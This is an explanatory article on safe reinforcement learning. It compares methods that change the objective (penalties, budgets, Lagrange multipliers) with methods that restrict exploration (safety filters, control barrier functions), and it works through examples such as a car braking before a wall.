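# Two families of safe reinforcement learning: changing the objective or restricting exploration

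## What are the two families of safe reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors are unacceptable, such as crashing a helicopter or giving a patient too much of a drug. Its methods fall into two families. Objective-based methods change the quantity that the agent maximises so that unsafe behaviour lowers it. Exploration-restricting methods keep that quantity unchanged and use a model of the system, or records of past operation, to limit what the agent may try while it learns.

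### Reward, cost and budget

An agent driving a car must learn to stop within a metre of a wall as quickly as it can, without touching the wall. The car starts at rest 100 metres away. The *state* of the car is its distance from the wall and its speed. The agent's *actions* are to accelerate, coast or brake, and its *policy* is the rule, possibly involving chance, that it uses to choose among them in each state. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, here −1 for every tenth of a second before the run ends, so quicker runs score higher. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

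At first, the agent knows nothing about how the car responds. It has to learn this through *exploration*, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real car, an agent searching for the last possible braking point will eventually brake too late.

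The reward makes matters worse. If a run ends on impact, the highest return goes to a policy that drives into the wall at full throttle, because nothing else stops the clock sooner. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each crash. The alternative is to record collisions in a separate signal, the *cost*, which is 1 on any step when the car hits the wall and 0 otherwise, and to set a *budget* $d$, the largest amount of cost that the designer will allow. The standard formal problem, the *constrained Markov decision process*, is then to maximise expected return while expected cost stays within the budget:

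$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs the policy might produce. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to 1999 work by the mathematician Eitan Altman.

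A policy that maximises return will often use up its budget. Suppose the car has only two driving styles, a fast one that hits the wall in 2 per cent of runs and a slow one that never does. With a budget of 0.01 hits per run and no discounting, the best policy is to toss a fair coin before each run and drive fast on heads. This is consistent with Altman's results, in which the optimal policy of a constrained problem may have to choose at random.

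### Three ways to state the requirement

The constraint in the formula limits an average, and policies with very different collision records can have the same average. If the car has a rubber bumper, a run can continue after a collision and include several hits. A policy that hits the wall once in 10 per cent of runs then has an expected cost of 0.1, as does a policy that hits it ten times in 1 per cent of runs. But a run is ten times as likely to include a collision under the first policy.

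An engineer may prefer to limit that likelihood directly, by requiring that the probability of any collision during a run stay below some small number $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that many robotics specifications take this form, and that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The probability of at least one failure can never exceed the expected number of failures. Ono and colleagues used this inequality in 2015 to replace the harder problem with an easier one, as Wachi, Shen and Sui report in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A budget of 0.01 on the expected undiscounted count therefore ensures that at most 1 per cent of runs contain a collision. However, a policy can meet the 1 per cent limit and still exceed the budget. If it hits the wall ten times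 in each of 0.5 per cent of runs, its expected count is 0.05, five times the budget. Discounting weakens the budget's guarantee, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a hit 200 steps into the run counts as only 0.13 of a hit.

A safety probability also needs a stated time period. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic constraint separately for each time step. If a system has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe at each of 1,000 steps, and the steps are independent, only about 37 per cent of runs will be free of failure.

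The strictest requirement tolerates no failure at any step, in any run. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express it as a limit on every transition rather than on an average, $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w$, and illustrate it with a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. Whether this requirement can be met depends on the environment as much as on the method. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that in domains with random outcomes, the chance of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. If the road in front of the wall may be icy, a guarantee of no collisions holds only down to an assumed minimum level of grip.

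### During training, or only at the end

Safety requirements also differ in when they apply. Training produces a sequence of policies. What Zhao and colleagues call safety after convergence requires the final policy to meet the limit, whereas safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to meet it. For example, a car that now stops perfectly on every run may have crashed forty times while learning to do so.

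The form of a safety requirement is strongly related to when it is guaranteed to hold. In the catalogue that Wachi and colleagues compiled, eighteen algorithms learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected cumulative cost. Twelve of them have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have a guarantee only for the policy after convergence, and one, DOPE, has a guarantee that also covers training. Of the eight algorithms listed under a fixed per-step limit, seven have guarantees both during training and after convergence. Researchers who rule out individual failures in this way have mostly had in mind planetary rovers and medical treatment, where a failure during learning is as bad as one afterwards. Methods that learn only from offline data, which is collected beforehand, count as safe during training because the agent does not act until training is over.

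### The 2015 division and its overlap

García and Fernández (2015) found no established taxonomy in the literature on safe reinforcement learning. Their survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divides the methods into those that modify the "optimization criterion" and those that modify the exploration process.

They distinguished four kinds of criterion among the objective-based methods. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst outcome. In an example they took from Matthias Heger's 1994 work, one policy has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ but can return as little as $44+2\gamma$, while another always returns $310+2\gamma$. The ordinary criterion ranks the first policy higher because its expected return is one point greater, but the worst-case criterion ranks the second higher. A risk-sensitive criterion subtracts a measure of risk, multiplied by a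 chosen weight, from the expected return. For the car, that measure could be the probability of reaching the wall. The constrained criterion is the budget of the constrained Markov decision process, and the fourth group consists of measures borrowed from finance, such as value-at-risk.

The survey's exploration-restricting methods use outside knowledge or a measure of risk. A designer can start the agent off with examples, derive a policy from a teacher's demonstrations, or have a teacher step in when a situation looks dangerous. Alternatively, a learned estimate of risk can make some actions less likely. An agent that begins without outside knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can mark that state as dangerous, so some accidents are unavoidable in a hazardous environment. For the same reason, most of the survey's objective-based methods aimed at a safe policy at the end and accepted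 accidents on the way. For instance, a method that Geibel and Wysotzki published in 2005 lowers a policy's score by its estimated probability of ending in an error state, and the agent has to run into error states repeatedly before the estimate is reliable.

García and Fernández acknowledged that the two families overlap. An agent mostly tries the actions that look best, so changing the objective also changes what it tries. Strictly speaking, they wrote, the exploration family therefore includes the other. If a collision subtracts a thousand points from the car's reward, the car brakes earlier after a few collisions and then gathers most of its experience further from the wall. The constrained criterion is also a borderline case. García and Fernández classed it as a change to the objective, although it keeps the same return to be maximised and only shrinks the set of permitted policies. They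 also noted that a risk measure used only to bias exploration would move to the other family if it were written as a constraint.

The two families differ in where the safety requirement acts. An objective-based method scores a whole policy for safety by including a safety term in the quantity that the agent maximises. Constrained problems usually belong to this family in practice, because the common way to solve them is to subtract the safety cost from that quantity, using an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. An exploration-restricting method limits which actions the agent may take, before it takes them.

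Later writers have kept this division, renamed it, or divided the field differently. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) still uses the 2015 headings. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) calls the families "reward shaping" and "safe exploration" and adds adversarial training as a third. Mestres and colleagues contrast optimising a policy under constraints with attaching a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Other surveys sort methods by how strongly they assure safety. Brunke and colleagues use three levels (hard, probabilistic and soft), and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) treats that scheme as the common classification.

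### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint is a safety requirement enforced by lowering a policy's score, so enough reward can outweigh it. A hard constraint is one that no executed action may break, whatever the reward. This distinction is not the same as the one between the two families. Objective-based methods often use soft enforcement and exploration-restricting methods often use hard enforcement, but the resulting behavior may not match those labels.

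With a penalty in the objective, the policy with the highest return never hits the wall, provided the car can avoid it and the penalty for a collision outweighs any benefit from saving time. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a ban on any violation can be encoded this way, by sending the agent into a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. There is some evidence that learning can reach such policies. Zhao and colleagues review a 2021 method by Ma and colleagues that puts a learned weight on safety into the objective and reached zero violations after convergence. Collisions still happened before convergence, and nothing in the mechanism prevents more if training stops short of the best policy.

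A restriction on exploration is only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on. One method described in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* hands control to a backup policy, a cautious policy held in reserve, whenever an action looks too risky. It assumes that the backup is safe with high probability, not with certainty. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes filters as aiming to satisfy either hard or probabilistic constraints. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a restriction based on a model built from sampled data sometimes misses an unsafe action. They place methods that only steer exploration with a safe rule of thumb in the class without formal guarantees, along with reward terms for risk.

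Specialists sometimes classify the same method differently. In 2019 Cheng and colleagues proposed correcting each action with a model that is partly known in advance and partly learned. Wachi and colleagues classify the method as safe both during training and after convergence. Zhao and colleagues list it under safety after convergence, but their account is more informative because they stress that the guarantee depends on a known form of the dynamics and on well-calibrated estimates of the unknown part.

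Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. García and Fernández called a minimum on expected return a hard constraint, because a policy below the minimum is inadmissible. Brunke and colleagues put limits on expected cost in their lowest level of safety, alongside penalties. Even a strictly enforced limit of this kind applies only to the average, so a single run can exceed it by any amount.

### Two meanings of "barrier"

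The word "barrier" has one meaning in each family. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, recall that barrier functions began in optimisation, as terms added to a cost function to keep the solution out of undesirable regions. A *barrier term* in reinforcement learning follows that pattern. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost, the agent might maximise

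$$J(\pi)+\mu\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big),\qquad \mu>0$$

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the budget $d$, so policies close to the limit score very badly. The term depends on a policy's average behaviour and does not check individual actions.

A *control barrier function* comes from control engineering. It is a function $h$ of the state, and together with a model it serves to test whether an action keeps the system in a *safe set*, a set of states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. For the car, merely not touching the wall is too weak a condition. Suppose the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the wall it is still undamaged and already beyond rescue. A suitable function for distance $x$, speed $v$ and braking power $b$ is

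$$h(x,v)=\frac{v^2}{2b}-x$$

which is the stopping distance minus the distance left. The safe set contains the states where $h\le 0$. (Many authors reverse the sign.) In the discrete-time form that Kushwaha and Biron give, an action passes if the model predicts

$$h(s_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le 1$$

If $\kappa=0.1$ and the car has a margin of 20 metres, the next step may reduce that margin by at most 2 metres. The car can approach the wall, but the limit on each step shrinks with the margin.

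A method can also combine the two ideas. In 2021 work on lane-keeping, Marvi and Kiumarsi added a control barrier function, weighted by a coefficient, to the cost that the controller minimises. Used this way, the function is part of an objective-based method, and Kushwaha and Biron caution that violations can still occur, particularly early in exploration.

### Four points of comparison

The most practical difference between the two families is what must be known beforehand. A method based on penalties or budgets needs a signal that indicates failure, and usually some failures to learn from, but it needs no model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues consider this its main advantage. They say a hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including its uncertainties, so provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. Other forms of prior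 knowledge are easier to obtain. For example, an algorithm that García and Fernández proposed in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) starts from a safe but mediocre baseline policy and improves on it by cautious exploration.

A method's family does not by itself determine when safety holds. The method of Mestres and colleagues belongs to the constrained-optimisation family, yet under stated assumptions it keeps the constraint violation small at every update with high probability if the initial policy is safe. How small the violation stays depends on the bias of the estimates and on how many runs the agent performs before each update.

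What a safety guarantee covers depends on the form of the constraint. If it covers only a policy's expected value on the safety measure, an individual run can still be unsafe. According to Kushwaha and Biron, methods with Lagrange multipliers provide safety in expectation, while filters with control barrier functions guarantee that the system stays in the safe set as long as some action passes the filter's test.

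The reward lost depends on how cautious a method is, and both families can be too cautious. García and Fernández found worst-case criteria overly pessimistic because these criteria give full weight to disasters that may never occur. Among methods that restrict exploration, Zhao and colleagues consider those that are safe throughout training generally more conservative, since the agent sees less of the state space. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a verified filter must never accept an unsafe action but may reject safe ones. If the car's model assumes weaker brakes than the car really has, the filter will slow the car too early on every run until the model is changed.

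## How large must a penalty for failure be?

The simplest objective-based method subtracts a fixed penalty $p$ from the reward when the agent fails. The agent receives $r-p$ on the step when it enters a failure state and the ordinary reward $r$ on every other step. The learning algorithm needs no other change, so the designer only has to choose $p$. If $p$ is too small, a policy that fails can still have the highest return. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, in a system without randomness and under fairly mild conditions, there is a finite threshold $p^*$ above which every policy with the highest penalised return avoids failure and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. The result does not carry over easily to systems with randomness, or to values that a neural network only approximates.

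### States from which failure is still avoidable

A designer can usually list the failure states, such as contact with the wall, but the mistake that causes a failure often comes much earlier. When the car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it can no longer stop in time, but with full braking it will not hit the wall for another two seconds.

The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It is the largest possible safe set, and for the car, the stopping distance defines it. From any state outside the kernel, the agent will fail in finite time whatever it does.

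The delay weakens the penalty. At a tenth of a second per step, the two-second delay lasts 20 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.9 a penalty of 100 then counts as only 12. After discounting, the penalty must still outweigh everything the agent can gain between leaving the kernel and failing.

### The threshold theorem

Massiani and colleagues assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent starts inside the viability kernel. They also assume that once failure is unavoidable, it occurs within $T_f$ steps. The basic version of the result treats failure as permanent, but a higher threshold extends it to systems that can recover.

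The argument compares the best that an agent can do outside the kernel with the worst that it can be left with inside. Let $R_U$ be the highest reward available outside. An agent that has left the kernel can collect at most $R_U$ on each step until it fails, and then pays the penalty, so its return is at most

$$R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}-p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

Raising $p$ pushes this bound down without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent always has the option of staying safe and never paying the penalty, so its best return has a floor that does not depend on $p$. At some finite penalty the bound outside falls below the floor inside, and leaving the kernel is never optimal. Solving for that penalty gives

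$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside, and $V_{\min}$ is the best safe return from the least favourable state in the kernel.

By the same reasoning, raising the penalty further above the threshold $p^*$ does not change the optimum. An optimal agent that starts inside the kernel never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether $p$ is just above $p^*$ or a thousand times as large. A larger penalty lowers only the values of states outside the kernel, which the agent never visits.

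The division by $\gamma^{T_f}$ makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure, and fastest for short-sighted agents. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit per second while it falls, and then breaks. The example runs in continuous time, with a time constant $\tau$ in place of the discount factor. For a one-second fall, the formula gives a threshold of about 27 when $\tau$ is a quarter of a second and 4.4 when $\tau$ is one second. With $\tau$ still at one second, a three-second fall raises the threshold to 39. Longer foresight does not always lower the threshold. When $\tau$ is 100 seconds, the threshold for the one-second fall is back up to 5.9, because the agent now gives full weight to the reward it loses on the way to the far end.

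The required penalty depends on the reward function as well as the timing. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target distance, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, the satellite could collect reward on its way to failure, and the required penalty rose to 111. When they instead subtracted reward for moving fast and for using the thruster, the required penalty was 136, because some safe states had lower values than unsafe ones. The car's reward of −1 per step creates the same problem.

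Smooth continuous-time models often violate the limit on the time to failure, because a system can stay near the edge of the kernel for an arbitrarily long time before failing. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the models. For example, a standard model of a walking robot implies that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps, which does not happen with real robots or people.

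### A worked example

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent must choose between two routes. The safe route pays 1 on every step for ever, so its return is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The shortcut pays 5 per step and then ends in failure. If it fails after three steps, its return without a penalty is $5(1+0.9+0.81)=13.55$, and the agent prefers it. The penalty arrives three steps late, so it counts as $0.729p$, and the safe route wins only if

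$$13.55-0.729\,p<10,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>4.87$$

For a shortcut that lasts $n$ steps the condition is $p>40/0.9^{n}-50$.

| Steps before failure | Return of the shortcut without a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | no penalty needed |
| 3 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 64.7 |
| 20 | 43.9 | 279.0 |

The general formula for $p^*$ gives 9.9 for the three-step shortcut and 69.7 for the ten-step one. Both are 5 higher than necessary because the formula allows for one more reward of 5 on the step where the failure occurs. In general, the formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but not the smallest possible.

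A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would need no penalty here, because the safe route returns 100 and even the twenty-step shortcut returns only 91. But changing the discount factor also changes which way of doing the task is optimal for the agent, so a designer cannot treat it purely as a safety setting.

### A bound for agents that plan with a learned model

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar bound. They charge an amount $C$ on every step after a failure, for ever, instead of a single penalty. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to failure within $H^*$ steps, then safe actions always have higher values than unsafe ones when

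$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

A penalty of $C$ at every step from failure onward is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of failure. In the example above, $C$ must exceed 0.49 for the three-step shortcut and 6.47 for the ten-step one. These correspond to single penalties of 4.9 and 65, so the two approaches agree. The designer has to specify which states count as failures and know how soon failure follows once the agent has left the viability kernel, but does not need to know the kernel itself.

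Thomas and colleagues' algorithm learns a set of models of the system from experience and uses them to simulate short runs, so many of the agent's failures can happen in those runs. It recalculates $C$ after each episode from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, where failure meant falling over or, for a cheetah-like robot, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm earned returns similar to or better than those of several algorithms that learn without a model, with a fraction of the failures.

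The tested program did not eliminate failures, and it differs from the one in the proof. The program in the proof uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and it plans for the worst of them. The proof assumes that the true next state is always in that set. Thomas and colleagues found that planning for the worst was probably too cautious and harmed exploration, so their tested program averages over several models instead. It also starts by collecting data with random actions, before it has a model that could predict a failure.

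### What changes when outcomes are uncertain

A penalty of 100 is enough to deter the agent from every shortcut in the table up to ten steps. But suppose the agent on the safe route can earn one extra unit of reward by taking an action that has a 0.5 per cent chance of immediate failure. If it failed, it would receive the penalty of 100 and lose the future return of 10, so the expected loss is $0.005\times110=0.55$. That is less than the extra unit, so the agent takes the risk. If it gets the same offer on every step, it accepts every time, and its chance of failing within 200 steps is 63 per cent.

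A penalty above 190 would make the agent refuse. But for a risk of one in a million the penalty would have to be about a million, and no finite penalty deters every risk, because risks can be arbitrarily small. In a deterministic system an unsafe action always leads to failure, so the penalty is discounted but never multiplied by a small probability. The theorem can therefore guarantee a finite threshold.

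Massiani and colleagues prove nothing about random systems, but they expect their result to extend to such systems if the viability kernel is replaced by a stricter set, the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If no such states exist, some risk is unavoidable, and they expect a penalty to make the agent worse at its task than it needs to be. They suggest a limit on risk in that case.

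A fixed penalty is poorly suited to enforcing a limit of that kind. In their example, an agent can do nothing or take an action that, on the next step, earns a reward of 1 and causes a failure. The discount factor is 0.1, so the reward and the failure each count as 0.1. With a risk budget of 0.01, the best policy takes the action with probability 0.1. Under a penalty $p$, taking the action with probability $\theta$ has the value $0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1p)$. The agent always takes the action if $p$ is below 10 and never takes it if $p$ is above 10. If $p$ is exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good. No penalty therefore reliably produces the best policy, just as no penalty would reliably make the car choose between its fast and slow driving styles with equal probability.

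Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, set a more modest goal for random systems, which is to make failure as unlikely as any policy can make it. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. If rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for ending in an unsafe state must be lower than both $R_{\min}$ and

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

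Here $D$ is the longest expected time a run can take to end. $C$ measures controllability, which is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. It is unrelated to the charge in the previous bound. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and $D$ is 10, the penalty must exceed 10 when $C=1$ and 1,000 when $C=0.01$. As with the 0.5 per cent gamble, the penalty must be large when policies differ only slightly in risk.

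An agent can hardly measure $D$ and $C$ from experience, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* sets the penalty from the spread of the agent's own value estimates and raises it as they change. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried it on a grid with a pool of lava, where random moves sometimes replaced the agent's own. The more often this happened, the larger the penalty the agent learned. The agent also failed more often, because it started next to the lava and sometimes slipped in regardless of the move it chose. In a harder simulated navigation task, the method failed much less often than two constrained algorithms with a budget of zero, but it also earned lower returns.

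Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random systems but don't test it in experiments. They call an action unsafe if it leads to failure with probability at least $\rho$ even when the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and they assume that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula for the penalty only makes sense if $q\gamma^{H}>\rho$. But they also remark that $q$ cannot exceed $\rho$, and in that case no penalty meets their condition when rewards are non-negative. The bound can help only if unsafe actions are far riskier than the cutoff $\rho$, with a clear gap between their risk and that of safe actions.

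### Why a sufficient penalty can still fail

The threshold theorem describes the optimal policy, not how the agent learns it. A larger penalty does not prevent the first crash, and rare failures are especially hard to learn from. If an action fails once in 10,000 tries and the agent has tried it 500 times, there is a 95 per cent chance that the agent has never seen it fail. In that case, even a very large penalty has had no effect on the agent's estimate of that action. A penalty also does not help with failures that the designer forgot to include.

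A large penalty for rare failures makes the returns very noisy. With a failure probability of 0.1 per cent per run and a penalty of 10,000, the loss per run averages 10 but has a standard deviation of 316. The agent must detect differences of a few units of reward through that noise. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained method, warns that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the updates and make policies too cautious.

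Experiments confirm that the size of the penalty affects learning even where it should not affect the optimum. When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower progress on the task. On the lava grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest penalty that is sufficient, although in theory any larger one would also work. Designers can rarely calculate that minimum, which is one reason for methods that adjust the weight on safety during training.

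A large penalty can also make values harder for a neural network to learn accurately. Above the threshold, the value of a state can drop sharply at the edge of the viability kernel, and the drop grows with the penalty. A table can represent any drop because each entry is separate. A network uses the same parameters on both sides of the edge, so fitting a value of −10,000 outside the kernel can distort the much smaller differences inside it that determine how well the agent does its task. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, and leave open whether a finite penalty is then enough.

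*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that in some problems the shape of the trade-off between objective and constraint means no fixed coefficient leads to the best permitted solution. With any coefficient, the solution either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary and performs worse as a result. A designer cannot check for this in advance without knowing the trade-off near the limit, which would mean solving the constrained problem first. This does not contradict the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, which covers exact values and a ban on any failure at all.

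The required size also depends on the penalty's form. Some designers penalize the amount by which the agent's expected cost exceeds the budget, instead of each failure. If they square that excess, small violations add very little penalty, because an excess of 0.01 becomes 0.0001. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

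Many popular algorithms also add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, so that the agent keeps exploring. This invalidates the exact result, because the optimal policy then gives every action some probability. Suppose the agent has one safe action and an unsafe one whose value is 10 units lower. If the weight on entropy, called the temperature, is 1, the agent takes the unsafe action about once in 22,000 choices. At a temperature of 5, it does so 12 per cent of the time. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved that no finite penalty exactly reproduces the constrained problem with this bonus, although larger penalties come arbitrarily close. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the *most likely* action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem, so a designer can train with the bonus and then always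 execute the most likely action. In a grid with a cliff, higher temperatures also moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge, which made it safer against random disturbances but slower to reach its target.

### A method that replaces the penalty with a safety margin

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a Bellman operator, a rule that updates the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build safety into this rule without a penalty for failure. The designer supplies a *safety margin* for each state, positive where the state is acceptable and negative where it is a failure. For the car, this could be the distance to the wall. The agent learns a safety value $Q^{\text{safe}}$, which reflects the smallest margin that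 its current policy will encounter, and uses it as a cap on the value of each action. Leaving out some details, the rule is

$$Q(s,a)\approx\min\Big\{\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\;K\,Q^{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\}$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. An action that leads to failure has a negative safety value, so its total value is negative however much reward it brings. The rewards are never negative, so an action that keeps the agent safe has a higher value.

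The designer no longer chooses $p$ but has to choose $K$, the scale of the margin. Returns may run into the thousands while margins are a few metres, and with a small $K$ the cap cuts off the return even in safe states. The agent then gives up reward to keep a larger distance from danger than it needs. Rao and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best safe return, under several assumptions, if $K$ is at least

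$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward and $\delta$ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that any of the safe policies in their analysis has inside the viability kernel. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 5 and $\delta=0.1$, $K^*$ is 550. If a safe policy can come arbitrarily close to the edge, $\delta$ is zero and no finite $K$ is guaranteed to be enough. The designer also needs to know $\delta$, which is no easier to find than the quantities in the formula for $p^*$.

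Still, a $K$ that is somewhat too small mainly reduces the agent's reward, whereas a penalty that is too small makes the agent unsafe. Rao and colleagues showed this in a problem small enough to solve exactly, in which an object had to stay within 1 unit of the origin while the reward favoured moving it towards a point at 1.2. The method caused no violations at any setting. It achieved the best safe return with $K=20{,}000$, but fell short by 0.54 on average with $K=10{,}000$ and by 5.6 with $K=1{,}000$. An agent trained only on the task and then forbidden unsafe actions fell short by 0.30, so it did better than the method with $K=10{,}000$.

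With neural networks, $K$ can also be too large. Rao and colleagues tuned it separately for their simulated robots, from 200 for a balancing pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker, and chose the highest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. When they raised it further, training on one of the walker tasks became unstable. The tuned agents were nearly free of violations in all eleven test environments, with a worst average cost of 0.03 per episode. But a designer who tunes $K$ this way on a real machine has to observe some violations to find the limit. The theory also does not cover safety during training. Rao and colleagues note that this would also require a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore.

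## Can the weight on safety be learned during training?

An algorithm can measure the cost of its current policy and adjust the weight on cost until the policy meets the budget. The designer then chooses a budget that has a meaning in the task, instead of a weight that is hard to guess because it has no such meaning. For example, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) found in *HASARD* that doubling a fixed weight on cost cut an agent's reward from 18.3 to zero in a video game where it collects health items and avoids poison. A learned weight usually brings the average cost close to the budget by the end of training, but it often lets the cost exceed the budget on the way, and it works poorly when the budget is zero.

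### From a constraint to an adjustable weight

The *Lagrangian* combines the expected return $J(\pi)$, the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ and the budget $d$ in one formula by means of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make this value as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower the value without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves the return $J(\pi)$. The policy with the highest value against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

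For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Writing out the two expectations gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\lambda d$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so the agent simply maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. As Kushwaha and colleagues show, the best value that the agent can reach for a given $\lambda$ has slope $d-J_c$ in $\lambda$. The opponent wants to go downhill, which gives the update

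$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big\}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while it stays within it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret its final value as the price of the constraint. A high price means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost a little.

Finding the right weight does not always produce the right policy. When the car should mix fast and slow driving, an adjustable weight has the same difficulty as a fixed penalty. While the weight is too low, the best response is always to drive fast, so the weight rises until the best response is always to drive slowly, and then it falls again. If the agent finds the best response each time, it keeps switching between the two. Its average risk over training is about right, but its final policy is either too risky or slower than necessary.

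### Why the correction comes late

Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.1, the multiplier starts at zero, and four successive policies have costs of 45, 35, 25 and 20.

| Policy | Cost | Cost minus budget | Multiplier before the update | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 3 | 2.5 |

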